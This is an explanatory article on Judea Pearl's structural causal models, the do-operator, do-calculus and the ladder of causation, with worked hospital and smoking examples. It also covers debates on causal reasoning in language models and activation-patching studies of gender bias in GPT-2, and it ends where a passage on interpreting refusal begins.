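# Judea Pearl's structural causal models, do-operator and do-calculus in machine learning

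## Structural causal models, the do-operator and the ladder of causation

A structural causal model describes a system as a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists use such models to work out what would happen if someone changed part of a system, often when they cannot run the experiment. The framework is mainly the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the 2011 Turing Award. In machine learning, Pearl and others use it to argue about what a system can learn from data alone, and researchers who study the insides of neural networks use it to design experiments in which they change a network's internal values and observe the output.

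### Origins

The practice of drawing causes as arrows goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright. He introduced path analysis in 1921 while trying to separate the effects of heredity and environment on the coats of guinea pigs. Economists added the treatment of interventions, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, trace to two sources. Trygve Haavelmo represented an intervention as a change to an equation in 1943, and Robert Strotz and Herman Wold called the operation "wiping out" in 1960.

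Pearl came to the subject from Bayesian networks, the graphs of probabilistic dependence that he developed in the 1980s. He credits a 1991 lecture in Uppsala by the philosopher Peter Spirtes with showing him how to join causal diagrams to the economists' equations. One slide showed how a diagram changes when somebody manipulates a variable. Pearl published the core of the theory in the journal *Biometrika* in 1995, followed by the treatise *Causality* (2000, second edition 2009) and, with the science writer Dana Mackenzie, a popular account, *The Book of Why* (2018).

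### The equations and the graph

A structural causal model has four components: the variables of interest; background factors, whose causes the model does not describe; a function for each variable of interest, which Pearl calls the variable's mechanism; and a probability distribution over the background factors. A mechanism may use other variables and background factors as inputs. In the standard case there are no causal loops, so one can compute each variable after its inputs. The background factors are the only source of randomness, and their values determine the values of all the other variables.

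Take a hospital with three variables. Z is 1 if a patient is severely ill, X is 1 if the patient receives a treatment, and Y is 1 if the patient recovers. The background factors are three independent random numbers, U_Z, U_X and U_Y, each uniform between 0 and 1. The mechanisms are:

- Z = 1 if U_Z < 0.5, otherwise 0
- X = 1 if U_X < 0.2 + 0.6Z, otherwise 0
- Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.7 + 0.2X − 0.4Z, otherwise 0

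Severe illness is thus a fair coin. Doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. The third equation gives four recovery rates:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mildly ill | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The equals sign in these equations is directional, like assignment in a computer program. Severity affects treatment, but treating somebody does not make them severely ill.

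The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose mechanism uses it: Z→X, Z→Y and X→Y. It shows which variables depend directly on which, but not by how much. Each missing arrow is an assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another. Z has arrows to both treatment (X) and recovery (Y), so it is a confounder, a common cause that would make X and Y correlate even if the treatment did nothing.

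### Seeing and doing

An analyst who has only the treatment and recovery columns of the hospital's records would see that treated patients recover slightly less often than untreated ones. Of the treated patients, 80% are severely ill, so their recovery rate is P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. Of the untreated patients, only 20% are severely ill, so their recovery rate is P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62.

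Pearl's do-operator expresses the question of what the treatment does. The expression do(X=1) replaces the mechanism of X with the constant 1 and leaves the other mechanisms and the distribution of the background factors unchanged. In the graph, this deletes the arrows into X, here Z→X, and is therefore called graph surgery. Everyone now receives the treatment whatever their condition, so half of the treated are severely ill, as in the whole population, and the recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. Under do(X=0) it is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50. The treatment therefore raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points, although in the records the rate is 4 points lower among treated patients than among untreated ones.

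Both calculations use the same four recovery rates but weight them differently. Within each severity group, treatment raises the recovery rate by 0.20. In the records, however, the share of severe cases is 0.6 higher among the treated, and severe illness lowers the recovery rate by 0.4. This reduces the treated group's rate by 0.24, leaving it 0.04 below that of the untreated. Graph surgery removes the 0.24 reduction because it makes treatment independent of severity. Given the graph, an analyst who also had the severity column could calculate the 0.70 from the records. Pearl's do-calculus gives general rules for when such calculations are valid.

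The error can also go in the opposite direction. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a case in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not, yet survival would be 25% if everyone took it and 40% if nobody did. The drug helps only people with a natural resistance to the disease. These people tend to show a symptom that prompts doctors to prescribe the drug, so most of the patients who take it are people it helps.

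Surgery gives the right answer only if the intervention leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, which may not hold. For example, if treating everyone exhausted the nursing staff, recovery would follow a different equation and the figure of 0.70 would be wrong.

A hard intervention fixes a variable at a constant, while a soft intervention gives it a different mechanism. If the hospital told its doctors to treat half of the mild cases instead of a fifth, the arrow from Z to X would stay and overall recovery would rise from 0.60 to 0.63. A randomised trial is also a soft intervention, because a coin flip replaces the doctors' judgement. The coin does not depend on severity, so the arrow from Z to X disappears, and a large enough trial will show recovery rates close to 0.70 and 0.50 in its two arms.

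### Three rungs

Pearl ranks causal questions on a "ladder of causation". The first rung is association, which includes asking how likely a patient is to recover if we see them receiving the treatment (0.58). The second is intervention, which includes asking how likely recovery would be if we treated everybody (0.70). The third is the counterfactual, which concerns a case that has already turned out one way, such as whether treatment would have worked for a severely ill patient who went untreated and did not recover.

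The patient's failure to recover is evidence about that patient, so the answer need not be 0.5, the recovery rate of severely ill patients under treatment. Pearl's procedure takes this evidence into account in three steps.

1. Infer the background factors from what happened. A severely ill, untreated patient recovers if U_Y is below 0.3. This one did not, so U_Y lies somewhere between 0.3 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely.
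2. Intervene. Set X to 1 and keep the patient's U_Y as it was.
3. Predict. With treatment the threshold rises to 0.5, so the patient recovers if U_Y lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The probability is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

The answer depends on using one random number to decide recovery both with and without treatment. If the model instead used two independent numbers, one for the outcome under treatment and one for the outcome without it, and kept the same thresholds, every probability on rungs one and two would stay the same. But failure to recover without treatment would then carry no information about the number that decides the outcome under treatment, and the answer would be 0.5.

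The figure is higher still in a third version, where severely ill patients recover untreated if the shared number is below 0.3 and recover under treatment if it is above 0.5. The three versions divide the severely ill differently.

| Severely ill patients who would | One shared number | Independent numbers | Opposed thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| recover only with treatment | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
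| recover only without treatment | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| recover either way | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| recover neither way | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Chance that treatment would have worked | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

In every column, 50% of severely ill patients recover with treatment and 30% recover without it. A trial can measure only these two rates, and the first and last columns show the extremes that these rates allow. In the first column the treatment never harms anyone, while in the last it prevents 30% of severely ill patients from recovering.

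Researchers have long disputed whether one of these columns must be the true one. Pearl assumes that a deterministic model lies beneath every probabilistic one, so the counterfactual has a definite answer even if nobody can find it. The statistician Philip Dawid rejects this as unwarranted metaphysics and holds that counterfactuals are meaningless unless real background factors ground them. Beckers (2025) proposes a compromise in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*. If a model contains every real cause and some chance remains, the outcomes under different treatments must be independent of each other, and the counterfactual has a single value. For the hospital, that value would be 0.5. The proposal requires a complete model, which is hard to defend here because the single variable Z barely describes a patient's physiology. Without that assumption, the evidence supports only the range from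 0.29 to 0.71. Beckers considers systems built by people, such as computer programs and AI systems, better candidates for the proposal.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard say that a higher rung collapses to a lower one for a given model if every other model with the same answers on the lower rung also has the same answers on the higher one. They proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that collapse almost never happens, so the answers on a lower rung almost always leave some answers on a higher rung undetermined.

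"Almost" here means that the models in which a collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them. A collapse does occur, for example, if X is a coin flip and Y always copies X. Observation and experiment together then determine every counterfactual about the pair.

Observational data (rung one) never determine the effects of all interventions (rung two). A construction from the proof, applied to the hospital example, shows why. Suppose a single background factor determines a complete patient record (severity, treatment, outcome), with the frequencies found in the real records, and each variable takes its value from that record. This model matches the data perfectly, but treatment has no effect in it, since recovery is 0.60 under both do(X=1) and do(X=0). It could not be distinguished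 from the original model with any number of records. To exclude it, one has to assume that independent background factors drive the three variables, and justify that assumption from knowledge of how hospitals work.

The theorem concerns what follows from lower-rung data alone, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result. A learner can combine the data with the assumptions in a causal graph, or collect rung-two data if it is able to intervene.

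*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) quantifies both points by measuring, in bits, how much a lower rung leaves undetermined. One of its constructions amounts to a root variable, m switches and m lamps. Without intervention, every switch and lamp copies the root, so an observer sees all zeros half the time and all ones the other half. The wiring shows only when someone forces a switch to 0, because the lamps connected to it go to 0 while the rest keep following the root. With ten switches and ten lamps, there are 100 possible wires. If each wire is present or absent at random, an observer who watches forever still lacks about 100 bits of information about the wiring and has at most a 1 in 2^100 chance of guessing it correctly. Ten experiments, one on each switch, reveal all the wiring, provided each gives the exact resulting distribution.

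Assumptions can also supply some of the missing information. Emadi shows that if the background factors are independent and every combination of values can occur, knowing the graph reduces the missing information about interventions to a constant number of bits, however large the system. Counterfactuals, on rung three, are harder to determine. For some systems, even knowing the result of every possible hard intervention leaves a gap in counterfactual information that grows with the number of variables.

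### Pearl on curve fitting, language models and agents

In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie placed the machine learning of 2018 on rung one and described it as fitting functions to data. Their argument holds even for a neural network with unlimited records, unlimited capacity and perfect training. Such a network reproduces the distribution that its data came from, but causal models that disagree about interventions can share that distribution, so predictive accuracy, however high, is no reason to trust the network on questions about interventions. Trained on the hospital's treatment and recovery columns, it would output recovery probabilities of 0.58 with treatment and 0.62 without. Both predictions would be correct, but a manager who set policy by them would withdraw a treatment that works. Pearl and Mackenzie's conclusion covered only systems that use rung-one data alone and have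 no causal model, a condition that people who quote it often omit.

Large language models put the condition in doubt. In September 2023 Pearl told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he had had to reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for training text that contains causal information. He said the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He had tried ChatGPT on an example from the book in which a captain signals, two riflemen fire and a prisoner dies. The rung-three question was whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had not fired. After some digressions about the danger of shooting people, and some prompting, ChatGPT correctly answered that the second rifleman's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway.

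Pearl conceded more than he needed to, because the theorem still holds. It only denies that one can reach rung two from rung-one data alone, and the mistake was to describe the training data as rung one. A corpus that contains the sentence "in a randomised trial, 70% of treated and 50% of untreated patients recovered" contains a rung-two fact about the treatment, and a network can learn it by ordinary next-word prediction. Wu and Yu similarly conclude in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* that models of the GPT-4 class refute Pearl's criticism of AI, while structural causal models keep their theoretical value.

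A separate question is how far a language model can go beyond the reports it has absorbed. On Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* podcast, a causality researcher recalls trying to trip up a GPT model by asking whether smoking causes lung cancer and whether lung cancer causes smoking. The model answered both correctly, but both answers could have come from medical writing, which states them many times over. Pearl told Mackenzie that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, and that someone who moved from the firing squad to an inoculation problem with the same structure would have to prompt it again from scratch. This was his impression of a 2023 system after a few conversations, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The benchmark studies that Emadi cites find that language models are uneven at causal reasoning, which fits neither a complete absence of causal structure nor a reliable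 grasp of it.

Pearl has only partly changed his mind about language models. In a 2026 interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, he called them "a great surprise" but doubted that the technique behind them would lead to human-level general intelligence. A Chinese-language account of the interview, 网易's *图灵奖得主Judea Pearl：理解因果的模型才能走向AGI* (2026), reports his view that much of their apparent causal ability comes from human knowledge and explanations already in their training text, and that future systems should combine language models with causal models.

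The other reply to the 2018 argument is that machines can act. Bareinboim and colleagues list reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, under rung two. Pearl placed it lower in 2023, at "level one and three-fourths". He said that a chess program that has played many games can compare the moves it has tried but can infer nothing about a move it has not tried, and that it would need a causal model to work out the combined effect of two actions from their separate effects.

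Describing machine learning systems as passive curve fitters seems dated now that AI agents can run experiments. An agent that edits a line of code, runs the tests and edits again is intervening on the program, and the results are rung-two data that nobody had to write down beforehand. Pearl's point about untried actions still applies, because the number of possible experiments quickly exceeds what an agent can run. Twenty on-off settings allow more than a million combinations, and an agent that has tested each setting separately needs some assumption about how they combine before it can predict the rest. An agent may well have learned such assumptions, in effect a causal model, from text and practice. The theorem doesn't settle whether it has, so one would have to examine the agent to find out.

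On rung three, an agent in the hospital could do no better than the doctors. However many trials it ran, it could only place the untreated patient's chance somewhere between 0.29 and 0.71, because nobody can treat the same patient again with the same background factors. But researchers can rerun software, including a neural network, under the same conditions by fixing the random seed and changing only one value.

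## Smoking, tar and cancer: the three rules of do-calculus

In the hospital example, an analyst who had the severity column could calculate the effect of treatment from the records, but often nobody has recorded the confounder. When the US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, tobacco companies replied that a hidden factor, perhaps genetic, might cause both the craving for nicotine and the cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher had made the same argument in the late 1950s. The physicist Michael Nielsen retells the dispute in the essay *If correlation doesn't imply causation, then what does?* and notes that settling it by experiment would mean forcing randomly chosen people to smoke, which would probably be illegal.

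Pearl's solution requires one more measurement, the tar in people's lungs. Let X be 1 if a person smokes, Z be 1 if they have tar deposits, and Y be 1 if they get cancer. U is the hidden factor. Suppose that smoking affects cancer only through tar, and that U affects both smoking and cancer but affects tar only through smoking. The causal graph is then X→Z→Y, with arrows U→X and U→Y. The records cover X, Z and Y.

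Do-calculus consists of three rules for rewriting a probability that contains a do-operator. Each rule applies only if the causal graph meets that rule's condition. If a sequence of rewrites removes every do-operator, researchers can compute the resulting formula from observational data.

### Blocked and open paths

The conditions all use d-separation, a test for whether a graph allows two variables to carry information about each other. A path is any route along the arrows, in whichever direction they point. Three arrangements can occur at a variable M in the middle of a path:

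- In a chain, A→M→B, A and B generally correlate. Observing M blocks the path, because A affects B only by way of M.
- In a fork, A←M→B, the common cause makes A and B correlate, and observing M again blocks the path.
- In a collider, A→M←B, the path starts out blocked, and observing M opens it. Pearl's example is a music school that admits applicants who have either high grades or exceptional talent. Among its students, low grades suggest talent, even if the two are unrelated in the population.

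Observing an effect of a collider also opens the path, because the effect is evidence about the collider. Tucci (2013), in *Introduction to Judea Pearl's Do-Calculus*, compares a chain or fork to a canyon pass that a boulder can block, and a collider to a sinkhole that cattle can cross only after something has filled it.

A set of observed variables d-separates A from B if it blocks every path between them. A and B are then independent, given those observations, in every model with that graph. The smoking graph has two open paths between X and Y. X→Z→Y carries the effect of smoking, and X←U→Y carries the confounding.

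### The rules

In the rules below, Y is the outcome and A is the variable each rule is about. H is the set of variables that an intervention already holds fixed, and W is the set of variables already observed. Either set may be empty.

- Rule 1, drop an observation: P(y | do(h), a, w) = P(y | do(h), w) if H and W d-separate A from Y in the graph without the arrows into H.
- Rule 2, exchange an action for an observation: P(y | do(h), do(a), w) = P(y | do(h), a, w) if H and W d-separate A from Y in the graph without the arrows into H and without the arrows out of A.
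- Rule 3, drop an action: P(y | do(h), do(a), w) = P(y | do(h), w) if H and W d-separate A from Y in the graph without the arrows into H and without the arrows into A. Where A is a set, its members that are ancestors of W in the graph without the arrows into H keep their incoming arrows.

Rule 1 is ordinary conditional independence, applied to the system after graph surgery. For rule 2, deleting the arrows out of A leaves only the back-door paths, which begin with an arrow into A. If the observations block all of these paths, A and Y are related only through A's effects, so observing A and setting A give the same prediction for Y. For rule 3, deleting the arrows into A leaves only A's own influence, and if none of it reaches Y, setting A makes no difference to Y.

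Rule 3 needs its exception because an observation can be evidence of the hidden factor. Stained fingers are evidence that a person smokes, and therefore that they may have the factor. If an experimenter forced everyone to smoke, the stains would no longer be evidence of the factor, so one cannot simply delete the action while keeping the observation.

Huang and Valtorta (2006), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, showed that rule 1 is redundant. Whenever its condition holds, rule 2 can turn the observation into an action and rule 3 can then drop the action.

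### The front-door formula

The aim is to find P(y | do(x)), the risk of cancer if everyone's smoking took the value x.

1. Split the risk by tar: P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)). This is ordinary probability.
2. Rule 2 changes P(z | do(x)) into P(z | x). Without the arrows out of X, the only path from X to Z is X←U→Y←Z, which the collider Y blocks.
3. Rule 2, used in the other direction, changes P(y | do(x), z) into P(y | do(x), do(z)). Without the arrows into X and out of Z, no path joins Z to Y.
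4. Rule 3 changes P(y | do(x), do(z)) into P(y | do(z)). Without the arrows into X and Z, no path joins X to Y.
5. Split this by smoking: P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x' P(y | do(z), x') P(x' | do(z)). The new letter x' stands for what people chose to do, as distinct from the imposed value x.
6. Rule 3 changes P(x' | do(z)) into P(x'). Without the arrows into Z, the only path from Z to X is Z→Y←U→X, and the collider Y blocks it.
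7. Rule 2 changes P(y | do(z), x') into P(y | x', z). Without the arrows out of Z, the only path from Z to Y is Z←X←U→Y, and observing X blocks it.

Putting the pieces together gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x' P(y | x', z) P(x')

The inner sum is the effect of tar on cancer, found by comparing people with and without tar separately among smokers and non-smokers, then averaging over the population. The outer sum weights this effect by the amount of tar that smoking produces. U does not appear in either sum, so one does not need to know what it is.

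If somebody had measured U, a shorter derivation would do. Split the risk by U instead of by tar. Rule 3 changes P(u | do(x)) into P(u), because smoking does not affect U, and rule 2 changes P(y | do(x), u) into P(y | x, u), because observing U blocks the back-door path. The result is the back-door adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) P(u)

This calculation gave 0.70 for the hospital. It is valid for any set of measured variables that contains no descendant of X and blocks every back-door path from X to Y. Tar doesn't qualify, because it is a descendant of smoking.

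The rules can identify some effects that neither the back-door nor the front-door formula can. Bareinboim and colleagues work through the "napkin" graph, W→Z→X→Y, in which one hidden factor affects W and X and another affects W and Y. No set of measured variables satisfies the back-door criterion, and no variable lies between X and Y for the front-door formula to use. The rules still give the effect of X on Y as a ratio of two adjusted probabilities.

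### Eight points out of 48

Some invented numbers show how much difference the front-door formula can make. Half the population smokes. Tar is present in 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, and the risks of cancer are:

| | No tar | Tar |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Smokers | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The observed risk is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.59 for smokers and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11 for non-smokers, a difference of 48 percentage points.

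To find the effect of intervening, we first compute the inner sum. If everyone had tar, the risk would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40, and if nobody did, it would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30. Making everyone smoke would give 90% of them tar, for a risk of 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.39. If nobody smoked, the risk would be 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.31. Smoking therefore causes only 8 of the 48 points.

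The other 40 come from the hidden factor. In the table, smokers have a risk 0.4 higher than non-smokers at either level of tar, and since smoking affects cancer only through tar in the graph, smoking can't be the cause of this gap. Tar adds 0.1 to the risk, and smoking raises the probability of tar by 0.8, so smoking raises the risk by 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

The correction can reverse the sign of smoking's estimated effect. Nielsen's essay uses deliberately unrealistic figures from Pearl in which 85.25% of smokers get cancer and 9.75% of non-smokers do. The front-door formula gives a cancer rate of 45.25% if everyone smoked and 49.75% if nobody did, so in this example smoking slightly lowers the risk of cancer.

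### When the rules cannot remove the do

An analyst who fails to remove the do might have missed a sequence of steps that works. If no sequence of the rules removes it, the effect is not identifiable, meaning that the graph and the data do not determine it. Pearl conjectured in the 1990s that the rules were sufficient in this sense, and two proofs from 2006 confirmed it, one by Huang and Valtorta and the other by Ilya Shpitser and Pearl. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2006) extended the result to effects within a subgroup, such as patients with a given test result.

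To show that an effect is not identifiable, one finds two models with the same graph and observational data but different results under the intervention. In a simple example in the style of Shpitser and Pearl's proof, both models have a hidden coin flip U, which X copies. In the first model, Y is 1 whenever X and U differ. In the second, Y is always 0. Without intervention, X and U never differ, so Y is always 0 in both models. Under do(X=1), however, Y is 1 half the time in the first model and never in the second.

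Finding the right sequence of steps can now be automated. A seven-line recursive procedure by Shpitser and Pearl decides whether an effect is identifiable and, if so, returns a formula. For the smoking graph, it returns the front-door formula. Packages for R and Python implement the procedure, and Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer (2026) analyse it in *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm*. The procedure is correct, although a published shortcut for predicting when it fails was misstated, as Shpitser (2023) explained in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*

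Completeness assumes that we know nothing about the mechanisms beyond the graph. A further assumption, such as linearity, can make an effect identifiable when the graph alone does not. Completeness also depends on which data are available. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, confirm the classical result for a single dataset covering all the measured variables, but show that it does not always hold for collections of partial datasets. In their counterexample, separate data on three pairs of variables determine the joint distribution of another pair, but no sequence of rules derives it.

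### The arrow that might be missing

The derivation depends on the assumed graph. If smoking also causes cancer by a route that bypasses tar, the graph gains an arrow X→Y. Step 4 then fails, because X still has a path to Y when an intervention fixes tar, and no other sequence of steps succeeds.

With the extra arrow, the invented figures are compatible with very different effects of smoking. The effect is the full 48 points if there is no hidden factor, and 8 points, as before, if the extra arrow carries no effect. The possible range is wider still, because half the population does not smoke and the data now do not determine what their risk would be if they did. The risk under do(X=1) is 0.5 × 0.59 plus 0.5 times an unknown number between 0 and 1, so it lies between 0.295 and 0.795. By the same reasoning, the risk under do(X=0) lies between 0.055 and 0.555. Smoking could therefore raise the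 risk by as much as 74 points or lower it by as much as 26.

More records of the same three variables would not reveal the mistake, because the original graph can fit any such records if U determines who smokes and cancer depends on both tar and U.

Pearl replies that every method of estimating effects from observational data makes assumptions of this kind, and that a graph at least makes them explicit enough to debate. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012), he complains that much of the literature on mediators states its assumptions as independence among counterfactuals, which he calls "rather opaque". He says this has led researchers to demand stricter conditions than they need. A lung specialist may have no opinion on whether two counterfactuals are independent, but can readily say whether smoke does damage other than through tar.

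This is a good argument for drawing the graph, and the causal hierarchy theorem supports its premise that some assumption is unavoidable. But the argument gives no reason to think that a particular graph is right. The 8 points are only as credible as the claim that smoking has no route to cancer except through tar, which is hard to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The do-calculus* mentions weaker calculi that assume less, using only the causal structure that one can reliably infer from the data. They would not help here, because each pair among smoking, tar and cancer remains correlated whether or not one controls for the third, so the data rule out no arrows.

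### Logged decisions and new populations

In machine learning, the smoking problem recurs whenever a system has to learn from logged decisions that somebody else made. Shpitser and Pearl's motivating example is a hospital that wants to use its past records to evaluate a new treatment policy before trying it on patients.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a clinic that assigns treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of its patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. The clinic's log omits age. With one setting of the example's adjustable parameter, 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 recover and none of those on treatment 0 do. Yet if everyone received the same treatment, 40% would recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1. A system that chose the treatment with the higher recovery rate in the log would therefore pick the worse one. Even if the log included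 age, the back-door formula would not work, because it needs some patients from each age group on each treatment, and no older patient received treatment 1.

Park and Lee's learner therefore runs experiments, but needs fewer of them because it discards combinations of interventions that the causal graph shows to be redundant or never better than another. Other researchers who learn from logs with hidden confounders add assumptions. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), most of them use causal methods such as instrumental variable regression, which relies on a variable that affects the outcome only through the action.

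The rules also apply to transportability, the problem of using an effect measured in one population to infer the effect in another. In Pearl's example, researchers want to apply the results of a trial in Los Angeles to New York, where the population is older. They add a marker S to the graph, pointing at each variable whose mechanism or background factors differ between the cities. They then use the rules to rewrite the expression for the effect in New York until no term contains both S and the do-operator. The do-operator can remain in terms without S because the trial has already supplied experimental data.

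If age changes the effect, the resulting formula weights the trial's result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population. Suppose a treatment adds 20 points to recovery among the young and 5 among the old (the numbers are invented). The average effect is then 15.5 points in Los Angeles, where 70% are young, and 11 in New York, where 40% are young.

Reweighting is sometimes wrong. Suppose the cities have the same age distribution but differ in language proficiency, which correlates with age but affects neither the treatment nor recovery. The Los Angeles average then applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. An analyst needs the graph as well as the figures to determine which case applies. Park and Lee use the same idea when data from elsewhere can only bound an action's reward. Their learner computes these bounds and skips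 the actions they rule out.

### Why experiments on networks seldom need the rules

Do-calculus is for people who cannot intervene. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that anyone who has the mechanisms can compute every causal quantity directly or by simulation. Researchers who have a neural network's weights are in that position, because the weights and architecture give every mechanism and no hidden factor affects the activations. In activation patching, a researcher overwrites an activation and lets the rest of the network run, which carries out the do-operation instead of inferring its result. The equivalent for smoking would be to set the level of tar in a person's lungs and observe the effect on that same person. The rules would matter again for someone who had only a log of the network's activations and no way to run the network.

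## Gender bias and refusal: interventions inside language models

A language model computes a probability for every word that could come next in a text. It does this in layers, each of which computes its activations from those of earlier layers. The network is therefore a structural causal model in which the activations are the variables and the arithmetic that produces each activation is its mechanism. The input text is the unit, the individual case in an experiment, like a patient in the hospital example.

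Researchers can overwrite any activation in a language model, so the hard part is finding which ones matter for a given behaviour. Pearl's mediation analysis can help because it measures how much of an effect passes through a chosen variable. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought it to language models in their study of gender bias, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*.

### From "nurse" to "man"

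Pearl's example of a mediator is aspirin. A drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects their disease. The drug therefore affects the disease indirectly through the aspirin and directly by every other route. Vig and colleagues treated parts of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, as mediators.

Their measure of bias, y, is the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one. For a nurse, that is "he" over "she".

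| Prompt | he | she | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the proportional change in y, which Vig and colleagues give as 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6. (Without rounding the two ratios first, it is about 93.8.) This effect reflects both stereotype and grammar. A model with no bias about nurses would have y = 1 for the first prompt but still have a total effect of about 12, because "man" calls for "he".

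Now let z be a mediator, such as one neuron. Write z(nurse) and z(man) for its values in the two runs, and y(man, z(nurse)) for the ratio when the network reads "man" but z keeps its value from the "nurse" run. Averaged over many prompts, the two effects are:

- Natural direct effect = y(man, z(nurse)) / y(nurse) − 1. The input comes from the "man" run and the mediator from the "nurse" run.
- Natural indirect effect = y(nurse, z(man)) / y(nurse) − 1. The input comes from the "nurse" run and the mediator from the "man" run.

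A drug trial cannot measure either quantity directly, because a patient would have to take the drug along with exactly as much aspirin as they would have taken without it, and nobody knows how much that is. In a network, a researcher can record z in one run and insert it into the other.

### Ten heads out of 144

In their neuron experiments, Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions into 2,873 prompts and ran them on five sizes of GPT-2. In GPT-2 small, the total effect averaged 112. It was only 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the effect comes from training rather than the architecture. The total effect was 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones.

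They also tested attention heads, the components that move information from one word's position to another's. They used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming", and changed "she" to "he". In GPT-2 small, giving ten heads their values from the "he" run had as much effect as doing so for all 144. Most of the other heads added little, and many reduced the effect.

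Researchers now call this kind of experiment activation patching. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) traces it to Vig and colleagues and to three other groups who published between 2020 and 2023. A researcher runs the network on a "clean" prompt that produces the behaviour and a "corrupted" prompt that does not, then repeats one run with some activations copied from the other. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they restore the behaviour, and the reverse tests whether corrupted activations disrupt it. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) writes the operation explicitly as a do-intervention on the network's graph.

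The choice of corrupted prompt determines what a patching experiment tests. For multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* uses some corrupted prompts with a different letter for the correct answer and others with different content. Patching between such prompts can separate components that handle the letter from those that handle the answer itself.

### Sufficient or necessary

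The ten-head result shows that changing those heads is sufficient to produce the effect, but not that it is necessary, because the effect might survive with the heads held fixed. To illustrate the difference, suppose a network's output depends on neurons A and B, which are both 0 when the input is "nurse" and both 1 when it is "man". We measure each effect as the difference between two outputs.

| Output | Total effect | Indirect effect through A | Direct effect with A held at 0 |
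|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if A or B is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 only if both are 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| average of A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose an output depends on two neurons, A and B. If a change in either neuron is enough to change the output, patching A produces the full change, but so does changing the input while holding A fixed. A is therefore sufficient but not necessary. If both neurons must change, patching A alone has no effect, even though A is necessary.

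The sum of the direct and indirect effects therefore exceeds the total effect when there is a backup route, and falls short of it when components work only together. Vig and colleagues found that the sum roughly equaled the total for attention heads. The heads' separate indirect effects also added up to within about 11% of their joint effect, so redundancy among heads seems to have mattered little in this task.

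Neurons behaved differently, as their separate effects in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3. Part of this gap may come from measuring effects as ratios. Ten neurons that each multiplied y by 1.6 would have separate effects of 0.6, adding up to 6, and a joint effect of 109. However, Vig and colleagues report that their results held under other measures, including simple differences in probability.

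The usual way to test whether a component is necessary for a behaviour is ablation, or switching the component off. Ablation can mislead because of self-repair, where later components make up for the missing one. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists self-repair among the reasons causal interventions do not give clean information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for a pattern of results instead of relying on one test. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and these results should hold on new examples.

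### Refusal on three rungs

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability researchers often claim more than their experiments support, and that Pearl's ladder shows by how much. Their running example is a chat model's refusal of harmful requests.

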